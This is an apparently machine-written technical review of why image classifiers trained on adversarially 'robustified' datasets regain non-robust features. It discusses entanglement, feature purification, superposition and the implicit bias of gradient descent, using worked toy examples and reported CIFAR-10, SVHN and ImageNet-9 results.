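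A better comparison is the budget an attacker needs to beat a model through its features. By linear interpolation between the rows of the table, higher-scoring attacks beat M on half of all test images at about 2.8/255, M_R at about 4.9/255, and M_adv at about 15/255. By this estimate, training on D_R makes a model's features less than twice as robust as M's, and adversarial training makes them about five times as robust.

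Crawford and colleagues measured a similar quantity, the smallest feature-changing perturbation. On CIFAR-10, its average ℓ∞ size was 0.013 (about 3.3/255) for M and 0.051 (about 13/255) for M_adv. The rough estimates above are close to these values, which is some reason to trust the estimate for M_R. There is no direct measurement for M_R, and one would be the most useful number to add to the paper.

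The estimate for M_adv may be too low. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that a perturbation of 16/255 may fool several models because it has damaged the image, rather than because the models share a particular sensitivity. JS_Δ is open to the same problem because it measures how far the siblings' output moves in any direction, including away from the attacker's target. If damaged images account for some of the high scores at 16/255, M_adv's features withstand more than 15/255 and M_R is even further behind.

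### The SVHN replication

The same experiment on SVHN gives a different order. At 8/255, M_R has the highest share of low-scoring attacks and M_adv the lowest, whereas on CIFAR-10 M_adv had the highest. The table gives the share of successful attacks with a score below 0.10, with dashes where the paper has no figure.

| Budget (ℓ∞) | M | M_R | M_adv |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3/255 | 34.7% | 31.9% | – |
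| 5/255 | 21.5% | 22.9% | 14.2% |
| 8/255 | 10.3% | 14.0% | 9.4% |
| 16/255 | 1.2% | 2.2% | 7.0% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.3% |

The results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN are more consistent when the models are compared by attack budget than by the shares at 8/255, on which the two datasets disagree. If clean accuracy on SVHN is between 90% and 95% for all three models, higher-scoring attacks succeed on half of the test images at about 4/255 against M, 6/255 against M_R and 12/255 against M_adv. The direct measurements for M and M_adv were 0.021 and 0.045, or about 5.4/255 and 11.5/255. M_R is again much closer to M than to M_adv, although the distance between M and M_adv is smaller than on CIFAR-10.

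Bugs also contribute a little more on SVHN. Under the same assumption about clean accuracy, low-scoring attacks at 8/255 fool M_R on about 11% of test images and M_adv on about 3%. They therefore account for roughly 8 points of the 50-point gap between the two models, and higher-scoring attacks still account for most of it.

### A second-order dataset

Crawford and colleagues looked for separate confirmation by repeating the rewriting procedure with M_R as the source model. They call the result D_R′.

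The images in D_R′ look like their starting images, as do those in D_NR, the set built from a standard model. The same thing happens on SVHN. If M_R had learned M_adv's features, the images in D_R′ should look like their targets, as those in D_R do. Crawford and colleagues take the resemblance to the starting images as a sign that M_R's features are closer to a standard model's than to M_adv's.

The comparison is only visual, and images can resemble each other to different degrees. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, rewrote the same CIFAR-10 test images using source models trained at a range of ℓ2 budgets. Images from less robust source models looked more like the random images they started from. The average distance between each image in D_R′ and its starting image could be compared with the averages for D_R and D_NR to place D_R′ on a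 similar scale.

Even an exact measurement would only confirm that small pixel changes can move M_R's activations a long way, which M_R's 2.0% robust accuracy already nearly implies. It wouldn't show whether those changes added a pattern that predicts the class in real photographs or exploited a flaw in M_R's representation, since either could bring the activations to the target.

Training a new network on D_R′ would distinguish these explanations, but Crawford and colleagues don't report doing so. A clean accuracy close to the 81.5% they got from D_NR would be strong evidence that M_R uses predictive non-robust features, while one near 10% would point to blind spots.

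### What "re-emergence" could mean

Crawford and colleagues describe their finding as a re-emergence of non-robust features. They make two different claims, that robust datasets still contain non-robust features and that robust features themselves contain them. M_R could come to rely on non-robust features in at least three ways, which have different consequences for building a better D_R.

The rewriting may have left some of the original non-robust features behind, and they could have survived through the source model. M_adv is not perfectly robust. Higher-scoring attacks at 8/255 fool it on about 17% of test images, so some of its activations are probably fragile. The procedure copies all its activations, including any fragile ones. M_adv may have learned to give the fragile ones little weight, but standard training on D_R does not discourage a new model from relying on them. Ilyas and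 colleagues say only that the images in D_R "primarily contain robust features".

The optimisation may also have added artefacts, faint patterns that predict the label in D_R but not in real photographs. Gradient descent moves each image towards a target of a known class, and it may leave a similar trace on every image whose target is a frog. A network trained on D_R could learn this trace along with the features of a frog. Li and colleagues compare non-robust features to backdoors, which are meaningless patterns that someone plants in training data to trigger a particular answer, and an artefact of this kind would be a backdoor created by accident.

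The remaining possibility is that D_R contains nothing extra, and M_R uses only parts of robust features. Suppose a robust feature is the sum of 100 small pieces of an image, each equal to 0.2y plus a little noise, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The sum averages 20y. The best attack spreads the change evenly and shifts the sum by 5 toward the wrong class, so the feature is robust. A network that adds up only four of the pieces gets an average of 0.8y, which the attacker can shift by 1. If the noise is small, four pieces are enough to classify clean images well, but the attack reverses the sign of their sum. A dataset that preserves the whole feature normally preserves these pieces too.

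Better optimisation or a more robust source model might remove leftover non-robust features, and a different construction might avoid artefacts. None of these changes would help if M_R is using parts of robust features, because removing those parts would damage the features that D_R is supposed to keep.

### Evidence for each possibility

JS_Δ does little to separate the three. M_R's sibling networks were also trained on D_R, so they are likely to share whatever M_R learned from it. An artefact found only in the rewritten images, and not in real photographs, would fool all five networks and score high. In this experiment, "features of the data" can therefore mean features of D_R.

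M_R classifies 84.5% of ordinary photographs correctly, so it can't rely only on artefacts, which are patterns that ordinary photographs lack. However, it could classify photographs by their real features and still respond to an artefact when an attacker adds one, just as a network with a backdoor works normally until the trigger appears.

Ilyas and colleagues also built a version of D_det with a robust network. Networks trained on it learned mainly from the visible content, so small perturbations computed from a robust model evidently carry few non-robust features that are useful on real photographs. This makes it less likely that gradient descent added many such features to D_R, although it changed the images by far more than the 0.5 allowed in D_det.

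Artefacts could also explain part of the same result. If the new network had learned nothing from the perturbations, it should have learned the shifted labels from the visible content about as well as a standard network learns the true ones, with an accuracy near 95%. It matched only 65.5% of the shifted labels. Some of the shortfall may come from a conflict between real features, but some may come from patterns that predicted the shifted labels in the training set but were absent from the test set.

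The most direct evidence that robustified images contain non-robust features of the original data comes from Springer and colleagues. They trained a ResNet-50 on their own version of D_rand, from which it could in principle learn only non-robust features. They then tested it on test images rewritten with a robust source model, where only robust features should predict the class. If both constructions had worked perfectly and the two kinds of feature were unrelated, its accuracy would have been about 10%.

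With a source model trained at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the network scored 23.4% on the rewritten test images and 46.8% on the originals. A control for leaked robust features, trained on a dataset like D_det, scored 14.3% and 21.9%. Both networks kept a little over a third of their margin over guessing on the rewritten images. On ImageNet-9, a nine-class set of larger photographs where guessing gives about 11%, the corresponding networks scored 28.6% and 24.4% on the rewritten images.

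These numbers are evidence that artefacts are not the full explanation. The networks had never seen a robustified image in training, so any features they recognised in the robustified test images must be ones they learned from perturbations of ordinary photographs.

Springer and colleagues argue that the non-robust features must be entangled with robust ones, since only robust features are useful in the rewritten images. But this assumes that the rewriting removed all other useful features, which the procedure can't guarantee. Any that remained would also raise the accuracy above 10%.

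The results for other source models slightly favor the parts explanation over the leftovers explanation. If the surviving signal came from fragile activations in the source model, a more robust source should leave less of it. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the network trained with random labels fell from 23.3% on images from a source trained at a budget of 1/16 to 21.4% at a budget of 1, while the control's rose from 11.1% to 13.2%. On ImageNet-9, the random-label network's accuracy rose from 24.3% to 31.4%. These results show little sign of the expected decline, but leakage of robust features could hide one in the random-label results, and the differences on CIFAR-10 are small.

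### Measurements that would settle more

Measuring the smallest feature-changing perturbation for M_R, in the same way as for M and M_adv, would replace the estimate of 4.9/255. Measuring it twice would be more informative, once with gradients from networks trained on D_R and once with gradients from networks trained on the original photographs. If both sets of gradients produced successful perturbations of similar size, M_R would be using non-robust features that photographs also contain. If only the gradients from networks trained on D_R produced small perturbations, artefacts would be the better explanation.

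A relabelling experiment on M_R would address the same question by training a new network on a version of D_det built with M_R. If that network did well on the true test labels, the attacks on M_R must contain patterns that are useful in real photographs. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses relabelling to look for such patterns in five medical image datasets, so the test is practical outside the usual benchmarks. Nobody seems to have run it on a model trained on robustified data.

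Leftover features are harder to distinguish from parts of what M_adv uses, because both are predictive in ordinary photographs and both survive in D_R. One could add a penalty to the rewriting objective for any correlation between the label and a standard model's non-robust features. If the penalty removed those correlations while the images still matched M_adv's activations, the features were leftovers. If every reduction in the correlation made the match worse, they were probably parts of what M_adv uses. Weak optimisation could also cause this second result, so only the first would be clear-cut.

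No direct reply to Crawford and colleagues, or independent replication of their scores for M_R, appears to have come out by early December 2026. The closest recent work, *Natural Jammers* (2026), studies unmodified images on which standard and robust models disagree. It describes non-robustness as a persistent result of how models and data interact, not limited to a small set of bad images. It also checks whether its conclusions hold across robust models with different architectures, norms and budgets. Crawford and colleagues trained their source models with a single norm and budget, so their results can't show how much M_R's fragility depends on that choice.

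## Why robust features contain non-robust ones

Crawford and colleagues favour the explanation that M_R uses only parts of robust features, since a dataset can't ensure that standard training uses them whole. They add that a dataset doesn't determine which features a network learns, because features depend on how the network processes its inputs. On this view, the robustness gap comes from trying to store robust features in a dataset, not from another weakness that robust features leave undefended.

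This condition is usually called entanglement. Crawford and colleagues support it with two earlier studies rather than their own experiment. A noise-free version of the previous section's sum of 100 pieces shows what entanglement would involve.

### A hundred weak coordinates

Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let each input be y times the 100-coordinate vector (0.3, 0.2, ..., 0.2). The sign of any single coordinate then classifies every clean input correctly. But no single coordinate is robust to an attacker who can change the input by up to 0.5 in ℓ2 norm, because changing that coordinate alone by 0.5 can turn 0.3 into −0.2, or 0.2 into −0.3.

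The sum of the coordinates, divided by 10, is robust:

f(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + ... + x₁₀₀) / 10

On clean inputs, y·f(x) is (0.3 + 99 × 0.2)/10 = 2.01. The best attack moves every coordinate by 0.05 in the wrong direction, which uses up the budget and lowers this value by 0.5, to 1.51.

Now suppose someone wants a dataset on which f is as useful as before and every single coordinate is useless. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

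E[ y·f(x) ] = ( E[y·x₁] + E[y·x₂] + ... + E[y·x₁₀₀] ) / 10

If every term on the right is zero, the left side is zero too. For the left side to stay at 2.01, the terms must add up to 20.1, an average of 0.201 per coordinate. So no method can achieve the aim of D_R here, which is zero correlation for every feature the source model doesn't use.

Suppose we run the actual rewriting procedure on this data, with f as the source model's only feature. Half the time, the random starting example already has the right label, so f matches and nothing changes. The other half, the descent starts from −y·(0.3, 0.2, ..., 0.2) and adds 0.402y to every coordinate, which gives y·(0.102, 0.202, ..., 0.202). Averaged over the two cases, every coordinate has a correlation of exactly 0.201. The procedure removes the first coordinate's advantage, which f ignores, and leaves all hundred coordinates predictive.

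### Two learners

The robustness of a learner trained on such data depends on which weights it picks. For example, two linear learners might both choose the smallest weights that give every training example a score y·Σ wᵢxᵢ of at least 1, and differ only in how they measure the size of the weights.

The first learner minimises the sum of squared weights. On the original data it uses every coordinate, with a weight of 0.074 on the first and 0.049 on each of the others. An attack of size 0.5 lowers its score from 1 to 0.75, so it is robust. The second learner minimises the sum of absolute weights. It puts a weight of 3.33 on the first coordinate, which carries the most signal per unit of weight, and zero on the rest. The same attack lowers its score from 1 to −0.67. Both learners have 100% clean accuracy.

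Entanglement therefore makes re-emergence possible but does not by itself produce it.

On the rewritten examples, the first learner gives every coordinate a weight of 0.05 and so reproduces f exactly. Rewriting the data only partly helps the second learner, which no longer favors fragile solutions but can still arrive at one. Its smallest possible total weight is 4.98, which f's equal weights achieve. A weight of 0.05 on the first coordinate and 4.93 on any one other gives the same total, but an attack of 0.5 easily defeats that solution.

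### Limits of the example

The example relies on the ℓ2 norm. An ℓ2 attacker must divide the budget among the coordinates, so a sum over many of them becomes harder to reverse. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every coordinate by the full budget at once. If that reverses each coordinate alone, it also reverses any weighted sum of them, so no such sum of non-robust coordinates is robust under ℓ∞.

Crawford and colleagues worked with ℓ∞ budgets, so the entanglement in their experiments must take a different form. The non-robust parts could use the same inputs, so that their sensitivities partly cancel when the parts are added. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both have mean 0.2y and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.1. The features 3x₁ − 2x₂ and 3x₂ − 2x₁ each have mean 0.2y, and an attacker can shift either one by up to 0.5, so both are non-robust. Their sum, x₁ + x₂, has mean 0.4y and can be shifted by only 0.2, so it is robust.

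The impossibility argument also requires the robust feature to be a sum of its parts. If x₁ and x₂ are each +1 or −1 at random and the label is their product, that product predicts the label perfectly, but neither x₁ nor x₂ correlates with it. A dataset could preserve such a feature while leaving its parts individually useless for predicting the label. A deep network's activations are not simple sums of pixels, so the argument shows only that zero correlation can be unattainable.

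### Goh's two constructions

Goh, in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), asked what useful non-robust features look like in linear models. For a linear feature with coefficients a, scaled to variance one, the correlation with the label that survives an attack is

E[ y·f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖_* / ‖a‖_Σ

Here ‖a‖_Σ is the standard deviation of the feature before scaling. The dual norm ‖a‖_* is the furthest an attacker can shift the unscaled feature per unit of budget. It equals the ℓ2 length of a for an ℓ2 attacker and the sum of the absolute values of a's entries for an ℓ∞ attacker. In the hundred-coordinate example, the formula gives 1 − 0.5/0.3 = −0.67 for the first coordinate and 1 − 5/20.1 = 0.75 for the sum.

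Goh applied the formula to classifying trucks and frogs in CIFAR-10, using the singular vectors of the data as features. These vectors are the separate directions along which the images vary. Those that captured fine detail were less robust than the others but also less useful, and no direction was clearly both useful and non-robust.

Goh then built such features by combining directions in two ways. The first takes every direction whose robustness is below a threshold, chooses each one's sign so that it correlates with the correct class, and adds them up. Each direction is nearly useless alone, but the sum is useful and still non-robust. The second mixes a robust, useful direction with a non-robust, useless one, much like adding noise to x₁ in the first section.

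The first construction and the hundred-coordinate sum differ only in how much signal they collect. The sum of n coordinates of mean 0.2y, divided by √n, has mean 0.2√n·y, while an attacker can shift it by 0.5 for any n. The feature is therefore non-robust with six coordinates, where the mean is 0.49y, and barely robust with seven, where it is 0.53y.

Goh regards the second construction as a flaw in the definition, since the fragility comes from contamination rather than anything fundamental. Ilyas and colleagues replied that contamination can't explain their D_det result, because the attack would reverse only the useless part of a mixed feature and leave the robust part pointing to the original class. They agree that the field still needs a more precise definition.

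The second construction also matters for D_R because any mixture that contains a preserved robust feature correlates with the label. "Every other feature" therefore cannot literally have zero correlation, even when robust and non-robust signals sit in separate coordinates. This causes a problem because training sometimes mixes in useless signals.

### What standard and robust networks share

Springer and colleagues distinguish non-robust features that respond to part of a robust pattern, such as the texture of a dog's nose, from those that respond to unrelated artefacts of the dataset. Besides the networks trained on perturbations, they ran ordinary networks on the rewritten CIFAR-10 test images:

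| Network | Original images | Standard source | Source trained at ℓ2 1/16 | ℓ2 1/4 | ℓ2 1/2 | ℓ2 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 94.1% | 58.3% | 79.9% | 75.1% | 69.2% | 56.3% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 1/2 | 86.5% | 9.9% | 18.2% | 70.5% | 86.5% | 70.0% |

The standard network correctly classifies 69.2% of the images rewritten with a robust source at 1/2. The robust network correctly classifies 9.9% of the images rewritten with a standard source, which is no better than guessing.

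Entanglement would produce this asymmetry. In the hundred-coordinate example, an input with the right sum also has mostly right coordinates, so a learner that uses one coordinate will usually do well on it. But correcting only the first coordinate of an input from the other class changes the sum from −2.01 to −1.95, which makes almost no difference to a learner that uses the sum.

A simpler explanation is that standard networks use some whole robust features alongside separate non-robust ones. They would then recognise images from a robust source because those images look like the right class, while a robust network would assign images from a standard source to the class of the starting images they resemble. The asymmetry shows that the two networks share something, but not that the standard network uses fragments of the robust network's features.

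It also nearly disappears on ImageNet-9. There the robust network scored 44.1% on images from a standard source, and the standard network scored 54.6% on images from a source trained at an ℓ2 budget of 1/2. ImageNet-9 images have four times as many pixel values as CIFAR-10 images, so training at the same budget may have produced a network that was only slightly robust.

A standard network does worse on images built from another standard network (58.3%) than on images built from a mildly robust one. Springer and colleagues attribute this to the number of parts a network can use. Any of several parts of a dog can identify it as a dog, so two standard networks may rely on different parts, but a more robust feature would include both sets.

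If so, adversarial examples should transfer better when the attacker computes them on a slightly robust network. Springer and colleagues tested this with ℓ2 perturbations of up to 2. Targeted attacks computed on a standard ResNet-50 mostly failed to make other architectures predict the target class. They succeeded far more often when computed on a ResNet-50 trained with a perturbation budget of about 1/16. Untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong answer, improved only slightly.

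### Similarity between robust networks

The other study that Crawford and colleagues rely on is *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022). It compares networks through their activations, which is difficult because features occur together in photographs. A network that detects cats by their ears and one that detects them by their tails respond to nearly the same photographs, so a measure based on correlated activations makes the networks look alike.

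*A Better Index of Similarity*, Jones's own account of the work, describes the remedy, the rewriting procedure behind D_R. Changing an image of a toucan until the tail network's activations match those for a cat produces a toucan with a cat's tail, and the ear detector doesn't respond to it.

Jones and colleagues compared nine architectures trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using linear CKA, a standard similarity score that runs from 0 to 1. The average similarity between architectures was 0.67 on ordinary photographs and much lower on rewritten images. However, as an architecture became more robust, its similarity to every other architecture rose, whether or not the other was robust. They also found an asymmetric overlap between robust and non-robust networks, and concluded that the two kinds of network have highly entangled representations.

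Nanda, Speicher and colleagues independently arrived at the same measure in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022). They compared two sizes of ResNet and two of VGG on CIFAR-10. Adversarially trained networks ignored many of the same changes to an image even when their architectures differed. But two ResNets shared fewer of these invariances when one had standard training and the other adversarial training, so the overlap between standard and robust networks is far from complete.

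In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) re-tested the 2022 result with four similarity measures on three datasets and found support for only part of it. For ordinary images from the full ImageNet, more robust networks had more similar representations. For ordinary images from CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only one of the four measures showed a significant rise in similarity. The networks' predictions on ordinary images agreed less as robustness increased, a difference that Klabunde and colleagues trace to the final classification layer. For rewritten images, similarity rose with robustness on all three datasets.

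The rewritten images matter most here because D_R consists of such images. But Klabunde and colleagues only compared networks trained at the same budget. They did not re-test the overlap between robust and non-robust networks, the finding on which the entanglement explanation depends. Robust networks could resemble one another without containing any non-robust features.

### Feature purification

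The theory in *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) gives a different account of how one feature can have a robust and a non-robust part. It models images as x = Mz + ξ, where the columns of M are d perpendicular patterns, z gives the amount of each pattern in the image, and ξ is noise. Only about k of the d amounts are non-zero, with k much smaller than d. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the amounts, Σ w*ⱼzⱼ.

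Allen-Zhu and Li prove that standard training of a network with one hidden layer gives many neurons weights of roughly this form, where c is a constant:

w ≈ Mⱼ + c · (k/d) · Σ w*ᵢMᵢ (over all i other than j)

The first term is a single pattern, which they call the pure, robust feature. The second, the "dense mixture", contains a little of every other pattern. A natural image contains only a few patterns, so it hardly affects the mixture. An attacker can add a trace of every pattern at once, which, ignoring constants, moves the mixture about √d times as far per unit of length as a natural image does. With d = 10,000 patterns, the factor is 100.

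In this model, standard training reaches almost perfect clean accuracy but almost zero robust accuracy, even with unlimited data. Adversarial training then removes the mixtures, which changes the weights only slightly but makes the network almost perfectly robust to perturbations of the same size. On CIFAR-10, Allen-Zhu and Li found that the neuron weights of AlexNet and ResNet-34 also changed little when adversarial training followed standard training, even though ResNet-34's robust accuracy rose from 0% to over 42%.

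Gradient descent produces the mixtures. Each step moves the weights in directions that currently correlate with the label, and the direction Σ w*ⱼMⱼ always does. With enough noise, that direction alone would classify badly, but a gradient step depends only on the local correlation, so the mixture keeps accumulating, even if training starts from the pure patterns.

Allen-Zhu and Li thus place the non-robust part in the weights. They attribute it to the bias of gradient descent together with the sparse structure of the data, and note that standard training finds the most robust solution on some simpler data. But the mixture is also a feature of the data under the 2019 definition. Since y is the sign of Σ w*ⱼzⱼ, the product of y and this sum is never negative. The mixture therefore remains predictive in any correctly labelled dataset that preserves the patterns, which is the same obstacle as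 in the hundred-coordinate example.

The theory can't fully explain M_R. Under the theory, D_R would contain the same patterns with the same labels as the original data, so standard training would add the same mixtures and M_R would be no more robust than M. In practice, M_R is clearly more robust than M at small budgets, so rewriting must have weakened something besides these mixtures. Allen-Zhu and Li expect natural images to have a richer structure than their theoretical model.

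One of their experiments comes close to testing re-emergence without a robustified dataset. They trained a ResNet-34 adversarially, froze its lower layers, reset the layers above to random weights, and trained only those upper layers in the standard way on CIFAR-10. The resulting model had 0% robust accuracy, even though its upper layers received only the outputs of robust layers. This fits the idea that robust features contain usable non-robust parts, though the frozen layers may also have passed on non-robust signals that the original upper layers did not use.

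### Superposition

Two papers from 2025 attribute the fragility to how a network stores features. A "feature" here is a direction in a layer's activation space that represents some property of the input. A layer with m dimensions can hold at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so if it stores more than m features, some of them must overlap, and activating one partly activates others. Storing more features than dimensions is called superposition, and the unwanted activation is called interference.

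The toy model in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden dimensions and reconstructs them. If the network packs the features evenly, any two overlap by about 0.2. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can shift the network's reading of one feature by ε by changing only that feature's input, or by roughly ε·√(1 + 99 × 0.04) ≈ 2.2ε by spreading the budget over all 100 inputs in proportion to their overlap with that feature. This estimate ignores the network's final non-linear step, which suppresses small interference. With the same data but 100 hidden dimensions, the overlaps could be zero, and the attacker would then gain nothing by spreading the budget.

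Gorton and Lewis varied how often each input feature was active, which controls how many features the network represents. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where pairs of features share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and the average interference between features was about twice as high in a non-robust model as in a robust one.

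Gorton and Lewis have less direct evidence from real networks. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to break activations down into separate features, on ResNet-18s with different levels of robustness. The autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations better, as expected if those networks have less superposition. In the last stage of the network, adversarial images made with PGD activated 2.8 times as many of these features as clean images did. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't change superposition directly in a real network, so they can't say how much of the network's vulnerability is due to superposition.

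*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) used an artificial task in which each input number counts as evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. This made it possible to check whether an attack had changed the correct answer. With 6 classes in 2 hidden dimensions, PGD's perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the best attack calculated from the network's geometry. With as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

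The data still matter in this account because they shape how the features are arranged. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random seeds arranged the features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. The transfer rate was 98% when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network.

Stevinson and colleagues also trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. On CIFAR-10, overlaps between the class directions predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had 10, one per class. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. Unlike Ilyas and colleagues, they argue that the same feature can be robust in a network that stores it separately and fragile in one where it interferes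 with others.

Superposition explains the relabelling experiments less well. Gorton and Lewis suggest that networks learn about real classes from adversarial images because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. But they also describe the attacked features as unrelated to the target except through superposition. If a perturbation makes a network classify an image as a deer by activating many features that have nothing to do with deer, a new network trained on such images should learn little about real deer. Correlations in the data might link some of those features to deer, but then the perturbation would contain predictive features of the data, as Ilyas and colleagues claimed.

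D_R may give a network fewer features to store than the original photographs do. This would reduce interference from superposition and could explain M_R's modest gain in robustness. Sparse autoencoders trained on M, M_R and M_adv would show whether M_R's degree of superposition falls between those of the other two, but nobody seems to have made this comparison.

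## What the learner contributes

The two learners in the hundred-coordinate example fitted the same data perfectly, yet one was robust and the other fragile, because they measured the size of their weights differently. In a neural network, many settings of the weights fit the data, and gradient descent tends to end at some of them and not others, even though nobody writes that preference into the training. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias. Several theorems describe data for which a robust network exists but gradient descent arrives at a fragile one.

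### Small weights are not the same as robustness

The theorems mostly concern networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, start from a known result about such networks. It assumes two classes, the logistic or exponential loss, and gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the network N classifies every training example correctly, its parameters θ keep growing, but their direction settles at a stationary point of this problem:

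minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ · N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

A stationary point meets the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be a minimum. Training is biased towards small parameters that still classify every example with a margin of at least 1.

For a linear classifier, the smallest weights also put the decision boundary as far as possible from the nearest example, so this bias favours ℓ2 robustness, but it may not do so for a network. Vardi and colleagues give an example in d dimensions, where d can be 3,072, as for a CIFAR-10 image. Each coordinate has one training example, which has the value √d (about 55.4 when d is 3,072) in that coordinate and zero everywhere else. Half the examples are labelled +1 and half −1.

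Two networks with one hidden neuron per example both output exactly the right label on every example:

- In network A, neuron j computes ReLU(2xⱼ·x/d − 1).
- In network B, neuron j computes ReLU(xⱼ·x/d).

The output adds the neurons for positive examples and subtracts the others. B has no bias terms and smaller weights. Its squared parameters add up to 3,073, compared with 6,148 for A, so B is better by the criterion above.

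B is also much less robust than A. In A, an example must move by 27.7 before a neuron belonging to any other example switches on. In B, all the other neurons are exactly at their thresholds, so even a tiny perturbation can activate them. Raising each of the 1,536 coordinates of the opposite class by 0.072, a perturbation of length only 2.8, changes a positive example's output from 1 to −1.

The general theorem covers m training points of length √d that are nearly perpendicular to one another. For such data, there is a robust network whose prediction on any training point changes only under a perturbation of size proportional to √d. But if both classes make up a fixed fraction of the data, every network that gradient flow can converge to is vulnerable to a perturbation of size order √(d/m). The same perturbation, added or subtracted depending on the label, flips the prediction on every training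 point. It depends only on the training data and works at any network width.

This result covers only robustness on the training points themselves, and m can't exceed roughly d/3 even if the points are exactly perpendicular. For random points, the limit is closer to √d. Vardi and colleagues experimented with up to d^1.5 random points and still found one small perturbation that flipped the classification of every point on or near the margin, which was at least 92% of them. However, the labels were also random, so there was no pattern to generalise, and they trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, far past the usual stopping point.

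### Clusters and averaged features

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new test examples. The data consist of k clusters with normally distributed noise. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, and every example in a cluster has the same label. For example, the class "animal" might contain clusters of cats, frogs and horses, and the class "vehicle" clusters of cars, ships and trucks.

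With enough training examples to cover every cluster, gradient flow produces a network that classifies new examples almost perfectly. Some network of the same kind can withstand any perturbation of length √d/8 on nearly all examples. But if there are k clusters, a perturbation of order √(d/k) flips the trained network's answer on nearly all of them, and this is of order d^¼ when k is about √d. Making the network wider doesn't help, so the failure isn't due to a lack of capacity.

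The robust network has one neuron per cluster, and each neuron has a bias term that keeps it off for all other clusters, so near any example the network's output depends on only one direction. The trained network's output depends on all k cluster directions, so an attacker can push slightly along each of them and the effects add up.

The perturbation points along u, the sum of the positive cluster centres minus the sum of the negative ones. Frei and colleagues prove that the sign of u·x alone classifies nearly every example correctly. Under the 2019 definition, u·x is therefore a useful feature, and it is non-robust for perturbation budgets above about √(d/k). The data contain both this feature and everything a robust classifier needs, and the training procedure determines which of them the network uses. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a role for the data in adversarial examples.

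Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, describe the trained network more precisely. They assume that the cluster centres are exactly perpendicular and follow gradient descent for a finite number of steps. Each neuron that pushes the output towards the positive class ends up close to a multiple of the average of all the positive cluster centres, and likewise for the negative class. The network then behaves as if it had only two neurons. Its accuracy is almost perfect on clean data but near zero under adversarial perturbations of order √(d/k).

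The case with 3,072 training points shows why a preference for small weights favours averaging. A network with one averaged neuron per class fits all the points, and its squared parameters add up to 3, compared with 3,073 for network B. A perturbation of length 1 can move any example to the averaging network's decision boundary.

The proof of feature averaging requires tiny starting weights and a dimension at least of order k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, that is ten billion before any constants. Li, Pan and colleagues also saw averaging in a simulation with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, so it doesn't seem to need such a high dimension, although they kept the starting weights tiny there too.

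Li, Pan and colleagues found a way to train a robust classifier without changing the inputs. If each label names the example's cluster instead of its class, the same kind of training gives each neuron the direction of a single cluster. Combining the cluster predictions into two classes then yields a classifier that resists perturbations of order √d. They also construct a network that fits the cluster labels almost perfectly but is as fragile as before, so the method works only because gradient descent finds a different solution.

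To test this on photographs, they merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. They trained one ResNet-18 on the two group labels and another on all ten labels, then combined the second model's outputs into the two groups. The model trained on ten labels was more robust under ℓ2 PGD. Ten labels are still not enough for practical robustness, because ordinary CIFAR-10 models also train on ten labels and have almost no robustness at standard perturbation budgets.

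### Changing the learner on the same data

If implicit bias causes the fragility, a different learner should be able to avoid it on the same data. Min and Vidal achieved this by changing the activation function in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024). They scale the data so that the K cluster centres have length 1, which puts any two centres √2 apart. No classifier can reliably withstand perturbations of half that distance, about 0.71. An averaging ReLU network fails at perturbations of about 1/√K, which is 0.32 for ten clusters and 0.1 for a hundred.

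In their version, a neuron with weights w outputs

ReLU(w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1)

With p = 1, the neuron is an ordinary ReLU. For an input x of length 1, a larger p multiplies the ReLU output by the cosine of the angle between x and the weights w, raised to the power p − 1. The neuron then responds less to inputs that point in a different direction from its weights.

This matters early in training, when neurons with very small starting weights change direction before they grow. Each neuron for the positive class turns towards a weighted sum of the positive examples that activate it and away from the negative ones. The size of each example's weight in the sum is proportional to the same power of the cosine. Suppose a neuron has a cosine of 0.8 with one positive cluster centre and 0.4 with another. With p = 1, the two clusters pull equally hard, and the neuron turns towards their average. With p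 = 3, the nearer cluster pulls four times as hard, so the neuron tends to align with it.

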